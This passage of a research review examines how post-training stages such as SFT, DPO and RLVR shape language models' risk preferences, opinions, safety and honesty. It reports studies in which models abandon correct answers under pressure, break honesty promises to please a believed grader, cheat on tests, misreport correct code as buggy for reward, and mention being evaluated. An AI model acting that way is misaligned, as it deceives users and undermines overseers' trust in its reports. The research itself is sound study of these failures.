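| 32B Think, RLVR | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 235 |

With stated odds, both Think models are close to the maximizer from the first checkpoint on. The one apparent exception, the 7B model's value of 509 for losses, has little effect on its choices. In the closest pair, a 33% chance of losing $100 against a 34% chance of losing $96, the fitted formula predicts that this checkpoint picks the better option about 94% of the time. After DPO, the predicted rate is above 99%. RLVR then leaves the other two parameters, σ and γ, unchanged.

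These questions can't show much after SFT, though, because a model that already takes the better option every time has no room to improve.

Ge and colleagues see no systematic effect of either DPO or RLVR, and suggest that the initial SFT stage is the main source of the difference between the two kinds of model. The lists, which leave more room for change, don't quite support this. RLVR seems to have no systematic effect. Of the 12 values of β in the table that it could have changed, two rise, four fall and six stay at the limit. But DPO raises nine of the 12, and the other three were already at the limit.

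These nine increases come from only three models, so they aren't independent results. Most are small or make no practical difference, but the 7B Think model's jump from 22 to 1,000 for gains does change its predicted choices. If one list has 16 payoffs of $5,000 and four of zero, and the other has 20 payoffs of $3,500, the fitted formula predicts that the model will choose the risky first list about 75% of the time after SFT and almost always after DPO.

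This may not be a change in preference. After SFT, the formula fits the 7B model's choices from lists poorly, with a typical error of about 31 percentage points in a choice share. The error falls to about 12 points after DPO and 3 after RLVR. So the SFT checkpoint's choices are better described as erratic than as showing a mild preference for the better lottery. The order of the options or mistakes in counting could be the cause.

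Unfinished replies could also be part of the explanation. Ge and colleagues cut every reply off at 1,024 tokens, whereas Ettinger and colleagues report that their reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens on average during reinforcement learning. Those problems were harder, but working through a list of 100 payoffs also uses up tokens. If DPO made the reasoning shorter or tidier, β would rise even if the model's preferences had not changed. Knowing the share of valid replies at each checkpoint would help to settle this.

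RLVR may have had one effect on the 7B Think model that β doesn't capture. With lists, σ fell from 0.98 to 0.73 and γ from 0.86 to 0.71, which is enough to reverse the example above, so the formula now predicts that the model would take the $3,500. But the 95% intervals for σ overlap (0.97 to 1.18 before, 0.47 to 1.11 after), and σ hardly changed in the 32B model. The drop is more likely to come from imprecise estimation than from a new preference for safe options.

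### Instruct went through the same first stage

The difference between the two models appears when Instruct learns to answer without reasoning, in a second round of SFT on direct answers. The initial SFT stage does not by itself separate them, because Instruct went through that stage too. Over the second round, β for gains fell from 1,000 to 309 with stated odds and from 22 to 1.4 with lists.

Training on direct answers may have erased a tendency to follow expected value, or the tendency may always have depended on the model writing out the calculation. Running the Think SFT checkpoint on the lotteries with an empty thinking block, a method Karouzos and colleagues used to measure variety, would help separate these explanations. If β dropped to Instruct's level without further training, the tendency would depend mostly on the written reasoning.

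Either way, the effect of reasoning SFT is easy to reverse, so a model can have been trained on millions of chains of thought and still not choose like a reasoning model.

Instruct's later stages are also the best evidence in this family against a general effect of RLVR. While its mathematics score nearly doubled, its β with stated odds fell from 320 to 215 for gains and from 142 to 121 for losses. With lists, β rose, but only from 2.9 to 4.8 for gains, far below Think's. Learning mathematics through reinforcement learning did not turn this model into an expected-value maximizer, although the lottery prompts ask for a letter and at most a brief explanation, which may have kept Instruct from using what it had learned.

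### Survey opinions and the order of training

With Olmo 3, researchers can only study the order of stages that its developers chose. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the order. Every training stage, including the reinforcement learning, used questions from American opinion surveys, so the study can't show what RLVR on mathematics does to values. It does show how SFT, DPO and GRPO differ when all three are used to teach the same thing.

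Liu and colleagues picked questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ: 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They divided each set in two and wrote 25 rewordings of every question in one part for use in training. Then they built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from one group ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They started from three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used five paths:

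- SFT only
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

In the main experiment, the earlier stages used balanced data, so only the last stage pushed the model towards one group. The agreement score is

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ count the questions on which the model gives the majority answer of each group. If a model gives the Democratic answer to 85 questions and the Republican answer to 15, its score for Democrats is 0.85. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic, it has amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

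On questions the training covered, all five paths amplified the imbalance. The two that ended in GRPO amplified it least, and the one with DPO before GRPO had the smallest effect. The path affected the result more than the model or demographic group did. On questions outside the training data, preferences shifted in the same direction, but less.

Reasoning before answering kept the models' agreement scores close to the share in the training data. Reasoning is associated with nearly uniform choices between lotteries, but it made choices on these opinions less lopsided, so it doesn't push every kind of answer towards one extreme.

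Liu and colleagues then tested how hard it is to undo a preference. They used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with agreement scores for Democrats from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained them further on different mixtures of answers from the two sides. A second round of SFT could bring every version back to 0.5, using a mixture that was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the versions near their starting scores, and the extreme ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to reach 0.5. When training included GRPO, some versions couldn't get back to 0.5 with any mixture.

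GRPO is weak here because it learns nothing from a group of answers with identical rewards. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight contain only that answer and produce no update. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason GRPO has so little effect after DPO, which makes the models very confident. It could also explain why GRPO amplifies a preference when the model starts out neutral but often fails to remove an entrenched one.

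Something similar may hold for lotteries. Once SFT has made a model's choice nearly certain, the model would rarely sample the other options, so even a reward aimed directly at the choice would have little variation to act on. RLVR on mathematics doesn't reward the choice at all, so any effect on it would have to be indirect.

Early preferences can also persist without showing in the agreement score, so two checkpoints with the same score can behave differently. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other group's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that had been neutral throughout switched 58% of the answers that had matched the group they leaned towards. Those that started out Democratic or Republican and became neutral in the second stage switched only 5% and 7%, respectively. When the researchers scaled down the weight changes from the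 last stage, models whose preference had reversed in that stage switched back on about half of these answers, while models that had kept their first preference switched almost none.

### Imitation can carry a teacher's preferences

The same study's results suggest that a difference which appears during SFT may still be related to reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues used pairs of models with opposite opinions as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three ordinary datasets, on common sense, general knowledge or grade-school mathematics, and a smaller student model was trained on the answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion. The students still differed in the same direction as their teachers, for every dataset, every training path and all three student models, two of which came from other model families.

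Olmo 3 Think learned to reason from QwQ-32B and R1, and R1's own training included RLVR. If that training made R1 favour expected value, Olmo 3 Think could have learned this preference from R1's answers. The chains of thought could also teach it more directly, since they show a model setting up a calculation and acting on the result. The checkpoints can't show whether either of these happened or whether imitating good mathematics by any author would have the same effect. Testing this would require training one base model on reasoning examples from a teacher trained with reinforcement learning and another on equally good examples from a source without such training.

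### Sycophancy appears during DPO

Studies of other traits in Olmo 3 show how much a stage's effect can depend on its data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that they answered correctly, then challenged each answer in one of 11 ways, such as telling the model that it was wrong and should admit the mistake. The 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate remained stable through RLVR.

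Few examples in the DPO data resemble this behaviour. Only 4% are conversations with several turns, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those. Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the two models that wrote many of the answers. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers, gives in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones.

DPO works as though it gave each answer y the reward

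r(y) = b · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the copy it started from, and b is a constant. When one model C writes all the preferred answers and another model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of how much more likely C is than R to write an answer. The student therefore moves towards whatever C does more than R, including habits that nobody was selecting for. In 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

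Trained only on the two Qwen models' answers, the student reached a rate of 35%. When the labels were swapped so that Qwen3 0.6B's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%. SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast between the two models' answers matters more than the preferred answers alone.

DPO doesn't always increase sycophancy. Sycophancy fell slightly at the DPO stage in Tülu 3, an earlier model family from the same institute whose preference pairs came from a larger pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in those pairs with answers from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that DPO itself makes models sycophantic, and a similar claim about RLVR and expected value would need the same care.

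Think's DPO stage used the same two Qwen models, with thinking on, which may explain the 7B model's jump on the lists of payoffs. Qwen3 32B is probably much better than Qwen3 0.6B at keeping a long calculation in order, and it may also follow expected value more closely. If so, DPO would pass on the difference even though the data contain no such lotteries. Training Think with the labels swapped and running the lotteries again would test this.

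### Unsafe answers follow another pattern

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often 12 Olmo 3 7B checkpoints gave real help with harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse, the base model gave real help in 39.0% of its answers. SFT lowered the rate to 3.0% for Instruct and 8.9% for Think. DPO raised it in both, and RLVR then lowered it to 3.9% for Instruct and 7.6% for Think.

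On a second benchmark, AILuminate, both finished models were less safe than after SFT. Instruct went from 4.8% to 9.8% and Think from 13.8% to 15.3%. SFT again made by far the largest change to this trait, but here the later stages partly undid it.

Think was less safe than Instruct at every stage. Latif and colleagues don't attribute this to reasoning alone, because the two models were trained on different data. But they also found that turning thinking on in the same Qwen3 model raised its rate of unsafe answers, by 1.7 to 9.1 points across the four sizes they tested. Comparing finished models would mix this effect of thinking with the effects of training.

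### Does reinforcement learning sharpen the answers?

RLVR could change measured preferences without changing what a model prefers, by making its most likely answer more likely. There is strong evidence that training as a whole has this effect, but the evidence for RLVR in particular is mixed.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) compared five base models with their finished versions on 22,267 factual questions, counting wrong answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. Qwen3 8B's count rose from 50 to 1,768, and the other models' counts rose by factors of 10 to 20. The paper also followed one model family through its training stages. SFT made the models less uncertain about their first word, and preference training then widened the gap between the leading answer and other answers.

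These errors were also stable. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question, the finished models repeated the same invented answer in 68.4% of cases. A model can evidently give an invented answer consistently, so consistent answers about lotteries or lives aren't evidence of a considered preference.

For RLVR, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, looked inside the model. They measured how many independent directions its internal representations use:

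effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction i. Variation spread evenly over four directions gives an effective rank of 4. If 97% lies along one direction and 1% along each of the other three, the rank is about 1.2. In the models that Li and colleagues studied after pretraining, SFT and DPO spread the representations over more directions, while RLVR compressed them and made the model's answers less diverse.

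Results from Olmo 3 don't fit this well. Karouzos and colleagues found that RLVR slightly increased the variety of Think's answers and slightly reduced that of Instruct's. Ettinger and colleagues tested the version of Olmo 3 that had only reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training raised both the success rate of single attempts at AIME problems and the share of problems for which at least one of 32 attempts was correct. If training had merely made the model repeat the answers it already gave most often, the first figure could have risen without the second.

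After DPO, Think's answers were less random than after SFT, but Think was more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. The two measures can move in opposite directions because fewer different answers can include more good ones.

The lotteries don't show sharpening by RLVR either. Sharpening would raise β at that stage, but β fell more often than it rose. In the Think models, most values were already at the limit, so the test could hardly have detected a rise. In Instruct, β had plenty of room to rise, and it rose with lists but fell with stated odds.

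### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The RLVR stages described so far all came after SFT and DPO, but Olmo 3's RL-Zero models skip both of those steps. Ettinger and colleagues trained five of these models, one each on mathematics, code, precise instructions, general chat, and a mixture.

The 20 models Ge and colleagues studied included no RL-Zero model. Latif and colleagues tested all five, but for safety, not preferences. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench.

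| Model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% |
| RL-Zero, mixture | 20.2% |
| RL-Zero, precise instructions | 10.3% |
| RL-Zero, general chat | 55.7% |

The reward clearly matters. Training on precise instructions cut unsafe answers by almost three quarters, while training on general chat increased them. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, the domain closest to the usual idea of RLVR, had the smallest effect and seems to have left safety roughly unchanged. That effect was also inconsistent, and on AILuminate the mathematics version gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the base model (39.2% against 35.4%).

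A refusal isn't a choice between two options, so this is weak evidence of how the same models would gamble or share money. Ge and colleagues' test could measure that with only 3,240 replies per model. The prompts would need careful wording, because Ettinger and colleagues found that simple prompts worked much better than the usual chat format when they trained directly from the base model. The base model would also need a prompt it can answer. Otherwise, RL-Zero might look more decisive only because it had learned to finish with an answer.

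## Why would rewards for correct answers change choices that have no correct answer?

A program that grades mathematics doesn't score choices between lotteries, so RLVR can change those choices only through habits that the model carries over from graded questions. The table lists four explanations, which can all be true at once.

| Explanation | Predicted effect of RLVR on choices | Test |
|---|---|---|
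| Calculation: the model treats the question as a problem and solves it | More choices of the option with the higher calculated value | Remove the numbers, and the effect should shrink |
| Pressure to answer: abstaining earns nothing in training | Fewer refusals and "no preference" replies, but no lean towards either option | Pay for abstaining in training, and such replies should return |
| Reward-seeking: the model picks what it thinks a grader rewards | Choices that match the model's beliefs about graders | Change those beliefs, and the choices should follow |
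| Other training sets the preferences | None | Compare checkpoints before and after RLVR |

### How a reward spreads habits that it doesn't score

A habit spreads in reinforcement learning if it is more common among the rewarded answers than among the rest. Suppose a model samples eight answers to a mathematics problem and writes out its calculation in four of them. Three of those four are correct, but only one of the other four is. Half of the answers are correct, so under GRPO each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages of the answers with a written calculation add up to 3 − 1 = +2, and those of the others to 1 − 3 = −2. The update therefore makes written calculation more likely, even though the reward depended only on the final results.

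*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form,

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w

where z is how much of the trait an individual has and w is how many copies it leaves. The paper tests the equation on a toy policy with a finite set of actions, trained with GRPO. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. With the same reward in every run, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation tracked the change closely.

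If every answer has the trait or none does, the covariance is zero and reinforcement learning can't select for the trait. This may be why RLVR had no consistent effect on the lottery choices of Olmo 3 Think, which had already learned to reason step by step. A run that starts from a base model, as R1-Zero's did, is more likely to show the effect.

### Treating the question as a problem with a solution

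The habit most likely to carry over from training to these choices is picking out the numbers in a question, combining them with a formula and reporting the result. In mathematics, this habit tends to give correct answers. If the model must choose between a 70% chance of $100 and a sure $60, it multiplies the probability by the payoff, gets $70, and takes the gamble because $70 is more than $60, even if it has no attitude to money or risk.

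If this explanation is right, the effect should be smaller when the question contains no numbers. The results on prices fit this prediction, since Qwen3-4B with thinking on gave a lower price for selling a mug than for buying one. The newest models also follow expected value in richer scenarios, but those scenarios still state two payoffs and a probability.

Removing the numbers isn't a clean test, because even a model that preferred higher expected value would choose less reliably without them. It often couldn't tell which option was better. The test needs questions where the better option is still obvious, such as a choice between a sure $100 and a very likely $1,000. A model that prefers higher expected value should still take the gamble, while one that only calculates when it sees a percentage might default to the sure $100.

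Calculation also doesn't determine what a model should add up. In a simple lottery, the only sensible quantity is the chooser's payoff. In the footbridge dilemma, a model can count deaths or apply a rule against killing. In a public goods game, it can calculate its own points or the group's just as easily. This explanation therefore supports firm predictions about lotteries and much weaker ones about moral dilemmas and games.

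### Why answering pays when abstaining earns nothing

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs k. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q)k

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then has a positive expected reward when the model's chance of being right is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, and with a penalty of 1, only if it is more than 50% sure. The usual RLVR reward has no penalty, so the threshold is zero and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

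GRPO applies the same pressure within a group of replies. If a model gives two correct answers, two wrong ones and four abstentions, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six replies gets −0.58. The advantages add up to +2.31 for the four attempts and −2.31 for the four abstentions, so attempts become more common even though half of them were wrong.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a general version of this rule in *Honesty Is a Race*. A reply that no checker examines gets a reward of b, an attempt that the checker accepts gets r, and a failed attempt gets nothing. An attempt with a success rate of p gets pr on average, so attempts should come to dominate when pr/b is above 1. The abstention threshold is a special case. Adding k to its three rewards changes them to 1 + k, k and 0, which leaves every advantage the same because GRPO compares each reward with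 the group's average. Then r = 1 + k and b = k, so pr > b becomes p > k/(1 + k).

In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a small Qwen model answered grade-school mathematics problems and received a reward of b for saying "I don't know". Before training, 70.1% of its answers were correct. The rule predicts that the model will stop answering once the reward for abstaining exceeds about 70% of the reward for a correct answer, which corresponds to a penalty of about 2.3 for an error. Bottman and Oblomkov compared this prediction with training runs in seven conditions, six of them about logic or code. In the abstention test, a run counted as collapsed if the model answered at most 20% of new problems. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed.

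Starting payoffs don't fully determine the outcome, because p can rise during training. In four runs on logic problems with pr/b at 0.95, just below the threshold, the share of honest answers fell at first but recovered to between 68% and 85% by the end. In four control runs, the same answers earned a random payment with the same starting average, which didn't reward getting better at the task, and the share of honest answers collapsed in all four.

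In the code experiments, a reward also changed answers to questions where the answer it favoured was wrong. The model could call a program correct and always receive a reward of b, or call it buggy and receive r if it gave an input on which the program failed. When pr/b was 3, the high reward for finding bugs led the two code models to call only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct. This is limited support for side effects on preferences, because correct and buggy programs are much more alike than a program and a lottery.

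Besides the pressure to answer, imitating another model's reasoning can make reasoning models abstain less. Tu and colleagues found that imitating R1 was enough to remove nearly all of the 14B model's abstentions on factual questions, as it was for the 32B Qwen model. The 14B model's accuracy on the questions that every version attempted fell slightly, from 12.5% to 10.5%, so it had become more willing to answer without knowing more. This is presumably because examples of reasoning usually end in an answer.

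This explanation predicts that reasoning models will be more willing to state a preference, but the evidence is mixed. Compared with GPT-4o, o1-mini evaded the lever dilemma less often but refused to answer the footbridge dilemma more often. Claude Opus 5.5 often declined to choose between gambles. Safety training can evidently outweigh any pressure to answer. Even when a model does answer more often, that pressure doesn't explain why it would choose the gamble over the sure amount.

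### Choosing what a grader would reward

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended task, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believe about their graders.

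Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a behaviour while another authority, such as users or the company's leadership, wants the opposite. The other set reverses these roles. Any difference in how the copies then behave on the same task shows how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers used fine-tuning because a capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognize that it is being tested.

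Researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a single OpenAI o3 training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish the job.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
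| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't reflect an increase caused by them. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the late model's honesty depended heavily on that belief than that a belief turned an honest model into a dishonest one.

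Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' choices changed little over training, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. In another experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

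All the o3 checkpoints come from one run, so the effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. This result is informative because RLVR also had no consistent effect on Olmo 3's lottery choices. But RLVR did little to improve Olmo 3 Think's mathematical ability either, so a longer or more demanding run might have a different result. In *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, about three more weeks of RLVR on the same data roughly doubled how often the 32B Think model mentioned that it might be under evaluation. This is some evidence that a longer run could matter, although mentioning a possible evaluation does not show that the model is trying to please the grader.

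Reward-seeking could explain a preference for higher expected value, if the model assumes that a question about odds has a correct answer. It could also explain a refusal to push a man off a bridge, if the model assumes that graders punish harmful advice. Because it can explain opposite choices, it needs a direct test. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders prefer safe options and another that graders prefer higher average payoffs, then offer both copies the same gambles. None of the studies of lotteries, dilemmas and games described above ran such a test.

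### Why varied training might favour general strategies

A model can earn rewards without thinking about its grader by learning a separate trick for each kind of task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training would favor thinking about reward over such tricks. In the toy model, every answer comes from either reasoning about reward or using a local trick. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and practice in one training environment (a type of task with its own reward) partly transfers to others.

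In a single environment, reasoning about reward can prevail over a local trick by succeeding more often from the start or by improving fast enough to overtake it. Transfer matters more when there are many environments. In a run of 1,000 updates, each local trick gets 100 updates if the run covers ten environments, but only ten if it covers 100. A strategy that transfers perfectly can learn from all 1,000 updates in both cases. More varied training therefore favours the general strategy, and in the toy model enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant even when it was very rare at first.

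The post explicitly assumes that reasoning about reward is an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local tricks. Its toy model also assumes that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other, which the post describes as probably unrealistic.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the question more generally. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research reports verifying the framework in experiments with different models and training pipelines.

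Reward-seeking could carry over from one environment to another, but so could other strategies. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic probably transfers well too, and it has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. If more varied RLVR brought a model's gambles closer to expected value, the cause could be either calculation or reward-seeking, and varying the training data alone couldn't show which.

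### Preferences that other training sets

Perhaps RLVR leaves preferences where it finds them. Other kinds of training can certainly move a model's attitude to risk a long way. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, aimed at a specific attitude, because people might be able to pay a risk-averse AI to cooperate even if its goals were bad. The target is the utility function

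u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is in dollars. A chooser with this function values a coin flip for $100 or nothing at about $38, so it takes a sure $40 over the flip. It isn't timid about everything. It values a 75% chance of $600 at about $138, well below the expected value of $450, but still takes it over a sure $5.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote this attitude into a "constitution", a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse". A frozen copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt served as the teacher. The student, without the constitution, answered open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty. Training moved its word choices towards the teacher's and did not score its answers against correct ones. The training questions excluded choices between two options with stated probabilities, the format of the main test.

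One test question offered a choice between two gambles:

- an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000, worth $14,280 on average
- a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000, worth $678,800 on average

The target chooser takes the first, because it has the smaller chance of the large loss. An expected-value maximizer takes the second without hesitation.

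The training made all four models more risk-averse, but by very different amounts. The two Gemma models roughly matched their teachers on the main test, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The ranking changed when the researchers changed the format, for instance by replacing percentages with words such as "likely". The best Qwen students then made the same choices as the target chooser 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the main test's format. For Gemma, the directly trained versions did at least as well as the students.

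The larger Gemma student shows how a model can have an attitude without calculating. When it had to divide a budget freely, it answered without any calculation. It was also too cautious on every question close to the target's point of indifference, so it had learned to be cautious without learning how cautious to be. Dhoot and colleagues measured knowledge separately with two standard tests, MMLU-Redux and GPQA, because a model that had only become worse at answering questions might appear to have changed its attitude.

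This experiment shows that training without a checker can set a risk attitude, but not that the attitude would survive later reinforcement learning, and there is evidence that it might not. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a reasoning model on a constitution that included a preference for America. Later reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the constitution's rules often eroded that preference. Ordinary RLVR on mathematics doesn't reward breaking any such rule, so it may erode earlier preferences less or not at all.

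Training can also change a model's answers without changing all of the internal processing behind them. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, a simple classifier fitted before the reinforcement learning could still read the truth from the internal activity of models that had stopped giving honest answers. Similarly, a model could start taking every gamble with a higher average payoff while its internal response to risk stayed much the same.

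### Which explanations fit the choices?

Calculation is the best explanation for the results on risk. It accounts for the sharp switch at equal expected values when thinking is on, the flat curves when it is off, and the incoherent prices for goods whose value the prompt doesn't give. The Olmo 3 checkpoints show that a model can learn to calculate by imitating chains of thought, and RLVR added nothing consistent afterwards. Two results are harder to explain this way. GPT-5.6 was almost exactly risk-neutral with its reasoning mode off, so either it no longer needs long deliberation to calculate or it learned risk neutrality in some other way. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models on questions that stated every number, which probably reflects other parts of its training.

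Calculation explains less about choices in moral dilemmas. Reasoning models saved the larger group more often when a car had to hit one of two groups, a choice that can be made by counting. o3-mini and o3 also endorsed pushing one person to their death to save five far more often when the prompt described the scene. But GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, usually endorsed it too when asked whether it was permissible, and turning thinking on changed few of the newer models' verdicts. A model has to decide whether a rule against killing applies before the numbers matter, and that decision is more likely to come from safety training and other stages than from rewards for correct answers. Those stages also explain the refusals, which the pressure to answer does not.

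Games provide the clearest evidence that something other than RLVR determines a model's goal. When told to maximize their own points, recent models defected almost every time in one-shot games, with or without reasoning. In Affonso's games, cooperation depended more on which company made the model than on its reasoning ability. Thinking can help a model find the best way to pursue whatever goal it infers from the prompt, which would explain why GPT-4o contributed less after writing out more steps of strategy.

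Reward-seeking doesn't explain the models' choices in the games well either. A model that treated points as its reward would keep all of them in the dictator game, but o1 and R1 both gave some away.
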